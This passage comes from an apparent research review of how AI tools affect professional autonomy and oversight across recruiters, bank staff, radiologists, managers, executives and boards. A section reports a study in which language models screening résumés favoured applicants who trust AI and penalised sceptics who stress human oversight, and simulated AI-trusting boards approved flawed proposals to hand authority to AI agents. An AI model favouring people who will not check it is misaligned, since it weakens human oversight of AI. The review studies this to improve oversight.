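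Evidence that AI tools make work easier does not show that they increase professional autonomy. Professionals and managers use AI more than most other workers and usually had more freedom to begin with, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would exaggerate any benefit to autonomy. Employers can also turn an optional tool into a form of direction without changing the software. If a bank requires every assessment to begin with the AI's draft, or sets targets on the assumption that officers will use it, an officer who would rather start from the accounts no longer has a real choice. A survey question about whether somebody uses AI would get the same answer before and after this change. Interviews, including those with recruiters, are a better way to find out how much choice workers have.

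Workers may also gain freedom in their own tasks while losing influence over how their organisation works. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, based on 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries, found that only a minority of workers reported algorithmic management. Its index of skills and discretion has improved over the past 15 years, but workers have become less able to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas. Eurofound does not attribute this decline to AI, and much of the period predates today's systems. The decline still matters for the use of AI because employers choose most workplace systems for a whole department or company. In the EU, 21% of employees have neither formal representation nor meetings at which they can express their views. A credit officer in that position may be free to use a chatbot as she likes but have no recognised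 way to object to the credit model's cut-off.

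## Interviews and observation inside workplaces

Interviews and observation can show which part of the job workers stopped controlling, and at what point, while surveys can count how many feel less free. In recruitment, much of this loss of control seems to happen before anyone compares two candidates. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who hire staff in the United States, mostly professional recruiters, between September and December 2025. All had recently used generative AI tools in their hiring work, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or software that takes interview notes. They overwhelmingly said they made the decisions themselves.

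### One hire, stage by stage

The interviewers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire. Together, the accounts show how a company might now hire a sales manager, although no participant described every step.

The hiring manager first tells a recruiter what the job involves. AI transcribes the conversation, sorts it into themes, and writes the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates. A director of recruitment whose team worked this way said the results needed little work. Deciding what makes a good candidate is a large part of recruiters' control over their methods, and here AI supplies an answer before anyone has applied.

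AI then screens the applications. One recruiter said she could advance the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved "almost blindly". Another did not feel she had to double-check the candidates her AI filter had removed. These recruiters have also given up control over which candidates they look at. Mistaken rejections are hard to notice because the recruiter never sees those candidates.

The recruiter interviews the remaining candidates while software records and summarises their answers. The summary goes into the file for the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but one recruiter said people very rarely review it. The manager therefore sees what the AI selected from the conversation.

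The recruiter and manager make the final choice without being told whom to pick, but by then AI has written the criteria, drawn up the shortlist and condensed the evidence. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because recruiters saw each of these tasks as low-level help.

A mistake made at an early stage can go uncorrected through all the later stages. Recruiters in one team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. When they asked their director whether they should have questioned candidates about its seventh item, he told them the item should never have been in the rubric. An overseer who looked only at the final scores might have found them consistent with the rubric and missed the mistake.

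The interviews do not show how much AI changed who was hired, because there were no comparable hires made without it. Recruiters used templates and standard scoring sheets long before generative AI, and a recruiter who copied last year's rubric also let other people set the criteria. In the director's team, the AI worked from the hiring manager's words, so some control may have passed to the manager. An employer could measure the AI's influence by having recruiters write their own rubrics for a random half of vacancies and comparing the shortlists.

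The recruiter who used the AI agent said she still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to do. This is reasonable if she checks that the agent applies her criteria correctly, for example by reading a random sample of the applications it rejected.

### What 22 volunteers can establish

Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 of them took part. The other three participants were an acquaintance and two people whom participants had referred. Participants had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the study leaves out recruiters who refused to use it. People who agree to an hour's interview about AI may also be unusually keen on it or unusually worried about it.

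Even if the researchers had chosen people at random, they interviewed too few to estimate how common a practice is. If 11 of 22 randomly chosen recruiters described a practice, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If one recruiter in ten follows a practice, about one in ten random samples of 22 would include nobody who follows it.

The way interviewers ask questions also affects the answers. Surati and colleagues worded a question about loss of skills to make admitting it seem normal. This probably made people more candid, but it could also have encouraged some to agree.

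A small sample can still show that something happens and how. One well-described case, such as the recruiter who approved candidates "almost blindly" and felt in control, is enough to refute the claim that a human final decision guarantees human control. Researchers can also use such accounts to decide what to measure in larger studies, for example how often anyone opens the transcript.

Interviews are much weaker evidence when people have little experience to report. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) recruited 24 workers through social media and word of mouth in early 2024 and asked them to imagine working with a future AI. Most of the service and healthcare workers had used AI little or not at all, so their answers are evidence of their hopes and fears rather than of how AI changes a job.

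### Pressure to use AI

Many recruiters had little choice about using AI. One said that her company's goals for the following year included using AI to be more productive, and that a leader had told each of them to look for more ways to use it. Others feared that they or their companies would fall behind competitors. But some of the pressure came from staff. At one company, a colleague from another team was demanding access to ChatGPT before it was clear why the team needed it.

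Recruiters believed AI had made applying so easy that they received large numbers of unsuitable applications, which they then needed AI to filter. They also became suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too well. Some judged candidates by gut instinct and by whether they would fit the company's culture, partly because they thought AI could not assess that fit.

Recruiters defended some of their discretion in this way, but this did not necessarily benefit applicants. One recruiter admitted that relying on her feeling about a candidate left "so much room for bias". By contrast, a chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because somebody on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on a take-home test.

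Some recruiters kept AI out of particular stages of hiring. One did not trust it to screen candidates, and another wanted none in interviews. But a recruiter with a year's experience could not think of any task AI should not do. Deciding where to exclude AI requires a view of which judgements matter most, which new staff may not have formed yet.

### Skills lost, gained and never learned

The recruiters gave several accounts of deskilling. One no longer wanted to read résumés because it was like reading a book. Another used AI to write technical screening questions and said she was "just reading from a prompter", although she knew proper training would teach her more. The recruiter with a year's experience feared losing access to ChatGPT and was trying to depend on it less.

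Surati and colleagues found deskilling most severe among junior recruiters. This is plausible, but only four of the 16 participants whose experience they list had worked in recruitment for five years or less. "Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for some junior recruiters, because those who have always used AI summaries may never have learned to take good notes. An employer would need to teach them this skill, whereas experienced colleagues might only need practice.

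Some recruiters learned from AI. One had ChatGPT write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and can now write some of them herself. The recruiter who read out AI-written questions also had AI explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to the specialists she was recruiting. The same person can therefore learn from AI in one task and use it to avoid learning in another.

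### Explaining decisions that staff did not make

Unlike recruiters with a chatbot, who can reject what it writes, the staff studied in *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) could not overrule the AI but still had to defend its decisions. Between 2018 and 2025, the researchers observed and interviewed staff at three large organisations, all of which used predictive rather than generative AI. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) summarises the study.

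| Workplace | What the AI decided | How staff first explained it | What they did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank | Whether to lend | Loan consultants hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | The same |
| Seed company | Which seeds to keep | Seed sorters hid the AI's reports and talked about colour or size | Learned to interpret the AI's images and used them in explanations |
| Consumer-goods company | Which job candidates to interview | Recruiters displayed the AI's scores | Redesigned the AI's report with its developers |

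Before 2017, the bank's consultants could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. After that, they entered the customer's data and clicked a button. When the AI refused a loan, it produced a page of reasons, but these often made little sense to the consultants. One was puzzled to read "unstable financial situation" about someone with an above-average income and no debts.

Consultants feared that if they admitted how little they decided, customers would see no point in talking to them. They kept the screen turned away from customers and offered familiar reasons, such as a new income threshold, even when the AI had not based its decision on them. One consultant told a customer that he must have a bad entry in his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he did not know about.

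Inventing a reason helped the consultant keep looking like an expert, but it harmed the customer. A bakery owner who is given an invented reason cannot correct the real problem. The bank also misses complaints that might have exposed a fault in its model. Some customers decided to try another bank.

At the seed company, sorters had judged quality by sight and touch. The new machines scanned and sorted the seeds immediately, so nobody could overturn a decision. Sorters at first explained the results by colour or size without knowing whether the AI had used either. Supply-chain managers complained that these explanations were too vague to help them decide where to send each batch.

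The sorters then studied the machines' images and worked out which features might mean late or uneven growth. They began meeting the managers every week, and the managers came to rely on their explanations when buyers complained. The sorters gained new expertise and more influence over what happened to the seed, but they did not regain control over which seeds to keep. Some accepted that the AI was better at choosing. One said he sometimes disagreed with the machine and then heard from buyers that the seed was good.

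The recruiters at the consumer-goods company had less to lose, because senior managers had often dismissed their judgement. They lost access to résumés and motivation letters but welcomed scores that managers found harder to dispute. When managers asked what a score of 59 meant, the recruiters spent four months working with AI developers on a better report. They chose which groups of employees to compare candidates with and wrote the score descriptions. This gave them considerable influence over how managers read the results, although the report looked as if the AI had produced it alone. Mayer and colleagues suspect that hiding their contribution may weaken the recruiters' position in the long run, but the fieldwork ended too early to tell.

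Harvard Business Review reports that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged. This fits the bank and the seed company well, but the recruiters at first showed managers the AI's scores with almost no interpretation.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. Staff hid the AI when their audience valued their expertise and displayed it when their audience did not. They improved their explanations only when they dealt with the same people repeatedly and heard their objections. Bank customers, by contrast, rarely applied for loans and tended not to argue. The theory is convincing for these workplaces, but three cases cannot rule out other explanations. A bank differs from a seed company in many ways besides how often staff meet the people they advise, and none of the three workplaces combined little contact with little respect for staff expertise. The bank could test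 part of the theory by asking refused customers how well they understood the decision and passing their answers to the consultants.

### The moral crumple zone

Staff who present an AI's decisions may also take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in this position absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In her account, blame fell mainly on the operators, although the design of the automated systems had contributed to their mistakes. *The Accountability Transfer Problem*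 (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that companies using AI likewise shift accountability to the workers with the least bargaining power.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers, including five at banks where an automated system approved or refused loans. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

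Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability–authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. The interviews show that bank staff had to explain the system's decisions, but not that their employers punished them for its errors. To show that, researchers would need records of whom employers blamed when decisions went wrong. Employers could also blame overseers who feel less responsible, as participants in the drone experiment did when only one action was available.

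Staff can also keep formal authority over a decision but find it hard to go against the AI. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The director's team had to justify disagreeing with the AI but not agreeing with it.

Lower-status workers sometimes defended their discretion by ignoring the system. A crew member at a multinational chain said that staff followed the automated schedule for a while after an inspection, then went back to arranging the work as they liked. A supply-chain analyst at another workplace saw such behaviour as a problem, because one person departing from the plan disrupted everybody else's work. Both views could be right, though the crew could not ask why the software kept giving the same person the same station, and quietly ignoring it was one of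 the few ways they could object.

### When radiologists and AI disagreed

The six doctors whom Lee and colleagues interviewed still made the final decisions and expected to evaluate the AI's suggestions. A 2022 study by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina shows that doctors in this position can respond to AI very differently, even in the same hospital. In three departments of a large American hospital, radiologists used image-analysis tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of bones. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

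Radiologists in all three departments had formal authority over the diagnosis, but only the lung radiologists used it to question the AI. They investigated disagreements with the AI, trying to relate its findings to what they knew, and consistently took its results into account in their final judgements. Radiologists in the other two departments used the results inconsistently.

Observation can reveal this difference, which adherence rates do not show. However, a study of three departments cannot establish why only one developed the habit of investigating disagreements.

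When staff cannot question an AI themselves, authority may pass to whoever interprets it for them. Mayer and colleagues cite research by Waardenburg and colleagues on police officers who struggled to understand reports based on AI predictions. The police officers came to depend on the intelligence officers who wrote the reports, and real authority moved to those intelligence officers rather than to the police officers or the AI.

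### From doing the work to supervising AI

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies, most of them large, in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports that where these companies used generative AI, professional and technical staff increasingly oversaw a process instead of carrying it out. Some customer service representatives, for example, now monitor a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves.

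Armstrong and Shah compare this with the change from operating a milling machine by hand to overseeing one that runs a computer program. People who supervise nuclear plants generally have interesting, well-paid work, while those who watch over factory machines are often paid less, and employers find their jobs harder to fill. Staff who supervise AI could likewise end up diagnosing difficult problems or checking routine text. The study found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed.

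Armstrong and Shah found that employees had significant discretion over how they used generative AI, and that tools staff adopted on their own initiative gave them freedom, though the benefits were hard to measure. An engineering director whom the report calls Mark used ChatGPT to build the visible part of an app, which was outside his speciality, and to run software tests he dreaded. He no longer had to call a friend or search a forum whenever he got stuck. However, the researchers often interviewed managers rather than the front-line staff whose jobs had changed. Managers such as Mark usually have more freedom to experiment, so the report may overstate how much choice others have.

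There is less evidence on staff who supervise AI agents. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi raised the familiar concerns about careless approval and lost skills in August 2026, but they did so in a position paper rather than a study of people at work. How employers describe an agent may also affect oversight. In an experiment summarised in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), managers caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee.

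In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied oversight as a regular job by following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. The assistant was a chatbot, but Faas and colleagues expect the work of checking large numbers of AI interactions afterwards to become more common as agents spread.

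The tutors felt mostly autonomous, but they disliked the repetition and the lack of contact with students, and they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, and the team used the comments to update the assistant only once. The tutors had freedom in how they did the job but very little power over the system they oversaw. A survey with questions only about the order, method and speed of their work would not have shown this lack of power.

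Faas and colleagues then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases, which gave them a sense of community. Neither removed their doubts about whether the comments mattered. Eight tutors cannot represent overseers in general, but it is fairly clear that to resolve such doubts, an employer has to act on what overseers report and tell them what changed as a result.

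## Evidence on managers, executives and boards

When a front-line overseer reports a problem with an AI system, someone with more authority has to act on it, usually a manager, an executive or, for the largest risks, the board. These people also use AI in their own decisions. There is less evidence about the more senior of them, because middle managers are numerous enough to survey but researchers can rarely sit in on board meetings.

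### Middle managers

A middle manager in a bank decides who works on which applications, sets targets and judges staff performance. She sees most of the AI's work through figures such as files completed, minutes per file and overrides, and opens few files herself. Software now also does part of her job.

The main evidence comes from the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It covered 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The OECD's policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the share of firms that had at least one of these tools.

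| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

A firm counts as an adopter even if its only tool is a program that draws up rotas, and the tools need not contain any AI. The number of types of tool a firm has is therefore more informative than whether it counts as an adopter. Over three-quarters of American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 types, while most Japanese adopters had only one.

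Sixty percent of the managers surveyed said the tools improved their decisions. The OECD attributes this to better information, faster decisions and more autonomy for managers. Nobody checked whether the decisions were actually better. Managers in the United States commonly thought the tools reduced bias in decisions, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

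Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by not being able to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). Suppose a program assigns the bakery's loan application to an officer who has never dealt with a small business, and the loan isn't repaid. The officer can blame the assignment, the manager can blame the program, and the executive who bought the program can point out that the manager was free to change the assignment.

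Almost 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD calls for more research on whether these safeguards work. Many managers do not know who is accountable, so some of the guidelines probably do not specify this.

### Why managers report more autonomy and workers less

Workers under algorithmic management tend to report less autonomy in the EU-wide AIM-WORK survey and in a Norwegian survey summarised by the think tank FEPS. Managers' experience is different, for several possible reasons.

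The simplest explanation is that the software moves decisions from workers to managers. If loan officers used to pick their own files and a program now allocates them by rules the manager sets, the manager has gained the control that the officers lost over which files they work on. Both surveys would then be right. The manager may later lose that control too, as the theory that AI centralises decisions predicts and as some of Amazon's warehouse managers have found. The OECD asked about tools for managing workers, not about software that directs managers, so its survey was better able to detect managers' gains in control than their losses.

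The surveys also measured different kinds of autonomy. AIM-WORK covered people's freedom in carrying out their tasks, while the OECD's finding concerns managers' freedom to make decisions. That freedom could increase simply because managers no longer have to wait for a colleague to supply the figures, even if a program schedules their time.

A third possibility is that managers had more say in choosing the tools. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, notes that 63% of firms said they consulted workers but that they mainly consulted managers. It adds that in Nordic countries, the harm to workers was smaller where they had real influence over company decisions. TUAC has an interest in this conclusion, but people plausibly object less to a system they helped to choose.

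The first explanation, that the software transfers control to managers, is the most convincing because it follows from what the tools do. Neither survey can confirm it because neither compared managers with their own staff. Researchers could test it by asking both groups the same questions in the same firms before and after a tool is introduced. If the explanation is right, managers should gain most from tools that allocate work and least from tools that only record hours.

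### Senior executives

Executives choose which decisions to give to AI and how many people will check its output. They also make large, infrequent decisions of their own, such as whether to enter a new market. They learn from reports about the AI systems used lower in the organisation, and increasingly consult AI directly.

Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite a large international survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025. Chief executives used it more often than other executives. Ferreira and Li also cite a survey in which 76% of executives saw AI agents as more like a co-worker than a tool. This view could affect how carefully executives check the agents' output, since managers in an experiment described earlier caught fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee.

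In an older experiment, *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI-based system more than advice from people, and the AI advice had a positive effect on their choices. They also thought more highly of the resulting decision, partly because using AI made the process seem more structured.

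This result resembles that of Logg and colleagues and, like it, does not show that people prefer AI to their own judgement. The experiment also cannot establish the "overreliance" in the paper's title, because the investment was hypothetical and had no outcome. Trusting the AI more was sensible if it would have given better advice than the human adviser. The finding that AI made the process seem more structured is more worrying, because the same appearance may reassure a board that asks how an executive reached a decision. The experiment also predates today's language models, which can produce arguments for a recommendation and replies to objections.

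More recent research suggests that AI may also affect whether executives recognise the limits of their knowledge. Ferreira and Li describe experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but were right less often, and their confidence rose sharply. If executives react in the same way, they may not ask someone who knows more. However, the experiments did not test executives' decisions, and executives who work with a finance director have other ways to discover a mistake.

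The quality of the advice also depends on how clearly the problem is stated. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested AI on strategic, tactical and operational business problems. Removing ambiguities from the problem improved the advice at all three levels, and helped most with keeping to the stated constraints. An executive who asks whether to expand lending to small businesses, without saying what losses the bank can bear, may therefore get worse advice. The study did not test whether executives would notice faults in the advice.

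Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2024 business simulation with 344 participants that tested whether AI could act as a chief executive. The researchers were impressed by its performance but concluded that it could not take full responsibility for the job. The simulation cannot show what happens when a real chief executive asks AI for advice before deciding.

Executives' decisions are hard to study because there are few of them and the right answer is seldom known. Forecasts are easier to study because they can be checked against what happens. A company could ask its executives to forecast next year's sales or the completion date of a project, let a randomly chosen half consult AI, and then have everyone revise their figures. A year later, it would know whether AI had made the forecasts more accurate or had only made the executives more confident in them.

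### Directors as users of AI

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and decides how much risk the company may take. Directors usually meet a few times a year and depend on papers that management prepares, and many now use AI to read those papers.

*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) is the most detailed survey, with 777 usable responses from board members. Nearly three-quarters had used AI in board work, at least as an experiment. Among users, 40% had it read or summarise board papers and 32% had it draft minutes, but only 20% used it to assess risks. The gains were mostly in time. Preparation took less time for 79%, while 30% said AI helped them ask questions in meetings.

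Only 14% had clear guidelines for using AI, and 53% said their board had never put the subject on its agenda. A third said their board had no AI expertise, and another 26% said it had only a general background in technology.

These figures probably overstate how much Norwegian directors use AI. Lang and colleagues worked with Orgbrain, a company that sells board software with AI features, and recruited partly through its customers. People chose whether to respond, and 57% of respondents used AI every day. The researchers treat their adoption figures as an upper limit.

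Only 13% of respondents were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker, whether or not they had received training, compared with 53% for AI as decision support. Lang and colleagues interpret this as a principled commitment to human judgement. Even if they are right, AI can still influence directors' judgement through the summaries they read. A director who would never let AI vote may still vote on the basis of two pages it selected from 200. The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues also insisted that they made the decisions, although AI had already written the criteria and drawn up the shortlist.

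American surveys suggest that companies often don't know how their directors use AI. In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, which Morrison (2026) describes in *AI*, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. More than half said their company had no policy on it. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a Society for Corporate Governance survey of company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff from March and April 2026. Among those at public companies, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings. Only 8% said their company expected directors to check AI output, for example by reviewing it or verifying its sources.

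Neither survey is strong evidence alone. Diligent, which sells board software, was involved in the first, and only 73 people at public companies answered the second survey's question about meetings. The surveys also covered different groups of companies. But they do not contradict each other, because a director can paste board papers into a chatbot at home without telling anyone, which leaves the company secretary unable to oversee the practice.

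*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents and human "boards" discussed the same business case. The AI board did better, according to *Aye robot*, an article for the Institute of Directors. The experiment tested how well boards discuss the information they are given, but not whether they can find out what management left out, which is a large part of oversight. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* also notes that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system as a voting director in October 2025.

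### What directors find out about the company

Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Could Reshape the Boardroom*, argue that AI can give directors more and better information, more quickly, and so narrow the gap between what they know and what management knows. They warn that well-informed directors may start to interfere in the running of the company.

Ferreira and Li reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a formal model of what chief executives choose to tell their boards. In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has to assess it. The difficulty of the problem and her own knowledge are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. She gets the assessment right if her knowledge is at least equal to the difficulty, which happens half the time. The board can help in the other cases, but asking for help suggests that she is less able and makes the board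 more likely to replace her.

An AI that can solve any problem up to a difficulty of 0.6 would solve 60% of all problems but only 36% of those she cannot solve, because these are harder on average. With its help, the share of problems left unsolved would fall from 50% to 32%. She could also consult the AI easily and in private, so she would have less reason to admit to the board that she is stuck.

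Shareholders who want the chief executive to keep talking to the board respond by choosing a friendlier board, which will sometimes keep her even when a better replacement is available. Because her job is safer, they can also pay her less. She ends up no better off, and the company loses value through weaker monitoring. If AI also makes her better at her own work, the company may still gain overall, but the board again becomes friendlier. Giving directors AI reduces these effects, but reverses them only if it improves directors' skills considerably more than the chief executive's.

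The model uses the same logic as Aghion and Tirole's account of why subordinates withhold information. It treats the board as a single person and assumes the company cannot stop its chief executive from using AI. Researchers could test the model's first step by checking whether chief executives who start using AI bring fewer unresolved problems to their boards.

Whether AI narrows the information gap probably depends on what the directors' AI can read. It cannot supply a fact management left out if it reads only the board papers, but if it can also search the bank's override records and complaints, directors may discover problems that management has missed or would prefer not to discuss.

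In late 2025, the Australian financial regulator APRA (2026) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, some of which were trying out or introducing AI to process loan applications. It found that many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI risks. It also found that boards relied too much on summaries and vendors' presentations, without looking closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour by the models.

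APRA also found that few companies monitored their models continuously for problems such as bias or declining performance, and that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI. A director who asked good questions might therefore have found that nobody could answer them. A regulator can see more of what happens inside a bank than a survey can reveal, so this is some of the best available evidence on boards. But APRA does not say how many boards had each weakness, and it chose large institutions, which may not resemble smaller ones.

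Directors also learn about AI largely from the managers they are supposed to oversee. In the survey published by Deloitte, 77% of respondents at public companies said management had briefed the board on AI in the previous six months, while 26% said outside experts had given presentations. Boards need management's briefings because management knows the company's systems best, but a board that hears from nobody else has no independent way to judge those briefings.

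ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed that their board oversaw AI. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half of the large companies in the S&P 100 index did so. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022, though only 5% of all directors had such experience. These figures measure disclosure, not the quality of oversight, since a board can oversee AI without disclosing it or do little despite disclosing that it does.

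Companies also write much more about AI in their filings than they used to, but the share of AI passages that describe it in actual operation has fallen by almost half. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025 and found that passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, while passages describing AI in actual operation became only 3.3 times as frequent.

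### Whether AI screening favours people who trust AI

AI could also affect oversight by influencing who gets hired and eventually promoted. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four versions of the self-introduction in each of 566 real résumés. One version expressed trust in AI, one expressed scepticism and stressed verification and human oversight, one neutrally mentioned AI as a practical tool, and one did not mention AI. Seven language models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

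All seven models chose the trusting version over the sceptical one more often than the reverse, with a gap of 42 to 81 percentage points between the share of comparisons it won and the share it lost. The models split when the trusting version was compared with the neutral one. GPT-4o favoured the trusting version by 37 points, while Gemini 3 Flash favoured the neutral one by 34. The models were more consistent in marking down sceptics, who lost even to applicants who did not mention AI.

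The sceptical applicants were familiar with AI and wanted to check its work, which is useful in an overseer. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Some employers may want staff who are enthusiastic about AI, but GPT-4o showed broadly the same preferences for jobs such as chef, where an applicant's opinion of AI hardly matters.

When the models compared different people, the advantage of trusting applicants over sceptical ones fell sharply, to between 0.5 and 19 points (6 for GPT-4o), because differences in qualifications usually decided the result. A preference of this size could still change close decisions, and an employer that screens thousands of applicants makes many of those.

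Mao and colleagues then used GPT-4o to simulate company boards. The five members of each board shared the same attitude to AI. They received the same AI-written analysis of each business proposal, then voted on the proposal. Some proposals had a fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or figures that did not add up.

| Board members' attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
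|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| Not mentioned | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical boards rejected most of the flawed proposals without rejecting more of the sound ones. The trusting boards approved every flawed proposal to hand executive authority to AI agents, compared with 72% of flawed proposals on other subjects.

This part of the study provides little evidence about real boards. Trusting members were instructed that human judgement is often slow, inconsistent or biased, and sceptical members were instructed to argue for manual checks, so much of the difference came from the instructions. Real directors also disagree with one another, and a small preference in screening would not fill a board with five people of identical views. The résumé experiment is good evidence that the models tested penalised a cautious attitude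 to AI, but the idea that this would eventually produce careless boards remains a hypothesis.

The remedy they tested had mixed results. They asked GPT-4o to score skills, impact and professionalism separately, and to record attitude to AI without counting it. The model's preference for applicants who trusted AI over those who did not mention it fell from 81 points to 14, but its preference for applicants who did not mention AI over sceptics rose from 13 points to 63. An employer that tested only the first comparison would have missed this increase.

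### How doubts get lost on the way up

Each level of oversight relies mainly on what the level below has recorded and passed on. Suppose a bank's credit model makes 10,000 recommendations in three months, and officers doubt 400 of them. They override only 100, because each override requires a written reason and a manager's signature. Their managers see an adherence rate of 99%. AI condenses the branches' reports into a page for the executives, who read that staff almost always agree with the model. The board is then told that the model is performing well under human oversight. It learns of none of the 400 doubts, even though everyone accurately reported what they received.

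Directors cannot tell from the summary whether the 99% reflects an excellent model, careless checking or unrecorded doubts, and neither can an AI they ask to analyse it.

A problem reaches the directors only if an officer records it, a manager passes it on, an executive includes it in the board papers and the final summary keeps it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, the directors learn of the problem only 41% of the time. A fault that affects many loans gives many officers the chance to report it, but their reports may all go through the same executive and the same summary, so one omission near the top can keep the directors from seeing any of them.

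AI may make branch reports harder to judge. Ferreira and Li cite research by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2024), who found that generative AI made the screening of applicants 4–9% less accurate because less qualified people used it to write like experts. Executives could have the same difficulty telling a careful report from a superficial one. They may also have fewer people to ask about a report. Babina and colleagues (2025), whom Ferreira and Li also cite, found that firms adopting AI had more junior staff and fewer middle managers.

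Senior levels also influence those below them. If executives treat a low override rate as a sign of success, as in Amazon's documents on its staffing software, managers have a reason to discourage overrides, and the rate will fall whether or not the model improves.

None of these studies followed a doubt from a front-line employee to the board, so this account combines evidence about separate levels of an organisation. The evidence does suggest some inexpensive precautions. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader recommends recording what the AI ranked, filtered and summarised, and learning from overrides and near misses instead of treating them as inefficiency. His opinion piece doesn't test these proposals, but a bank could easily try them. It could let officers flag a doubt without overriding the model, and report the number of flags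 alongside the adherence rate.

Directors could also read a few complete, randomly chosen loan files before each meeting and talk to the officers who handled them, without management in the room. If the bank plants cases with known errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, the board can ask how many the officers caught. It could also test the reporting chain by having internal auditors record an invented but realistic problem at one branch and checking whether it appears in the board papers.

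## Inquiries, court rulings and legal duties of human review

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary, but laws now require some. Judges and public inquiries have examined cases in which the people who were supposed to check a system did not stop it from doing harm.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The duties apply to high-risk systems, including many of those used to hire and manage staff, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. A system used to decide on a bakery's loan would be covered only if it assessed the owner as an individual, because the credit scoring of companies does not count as high-risk.

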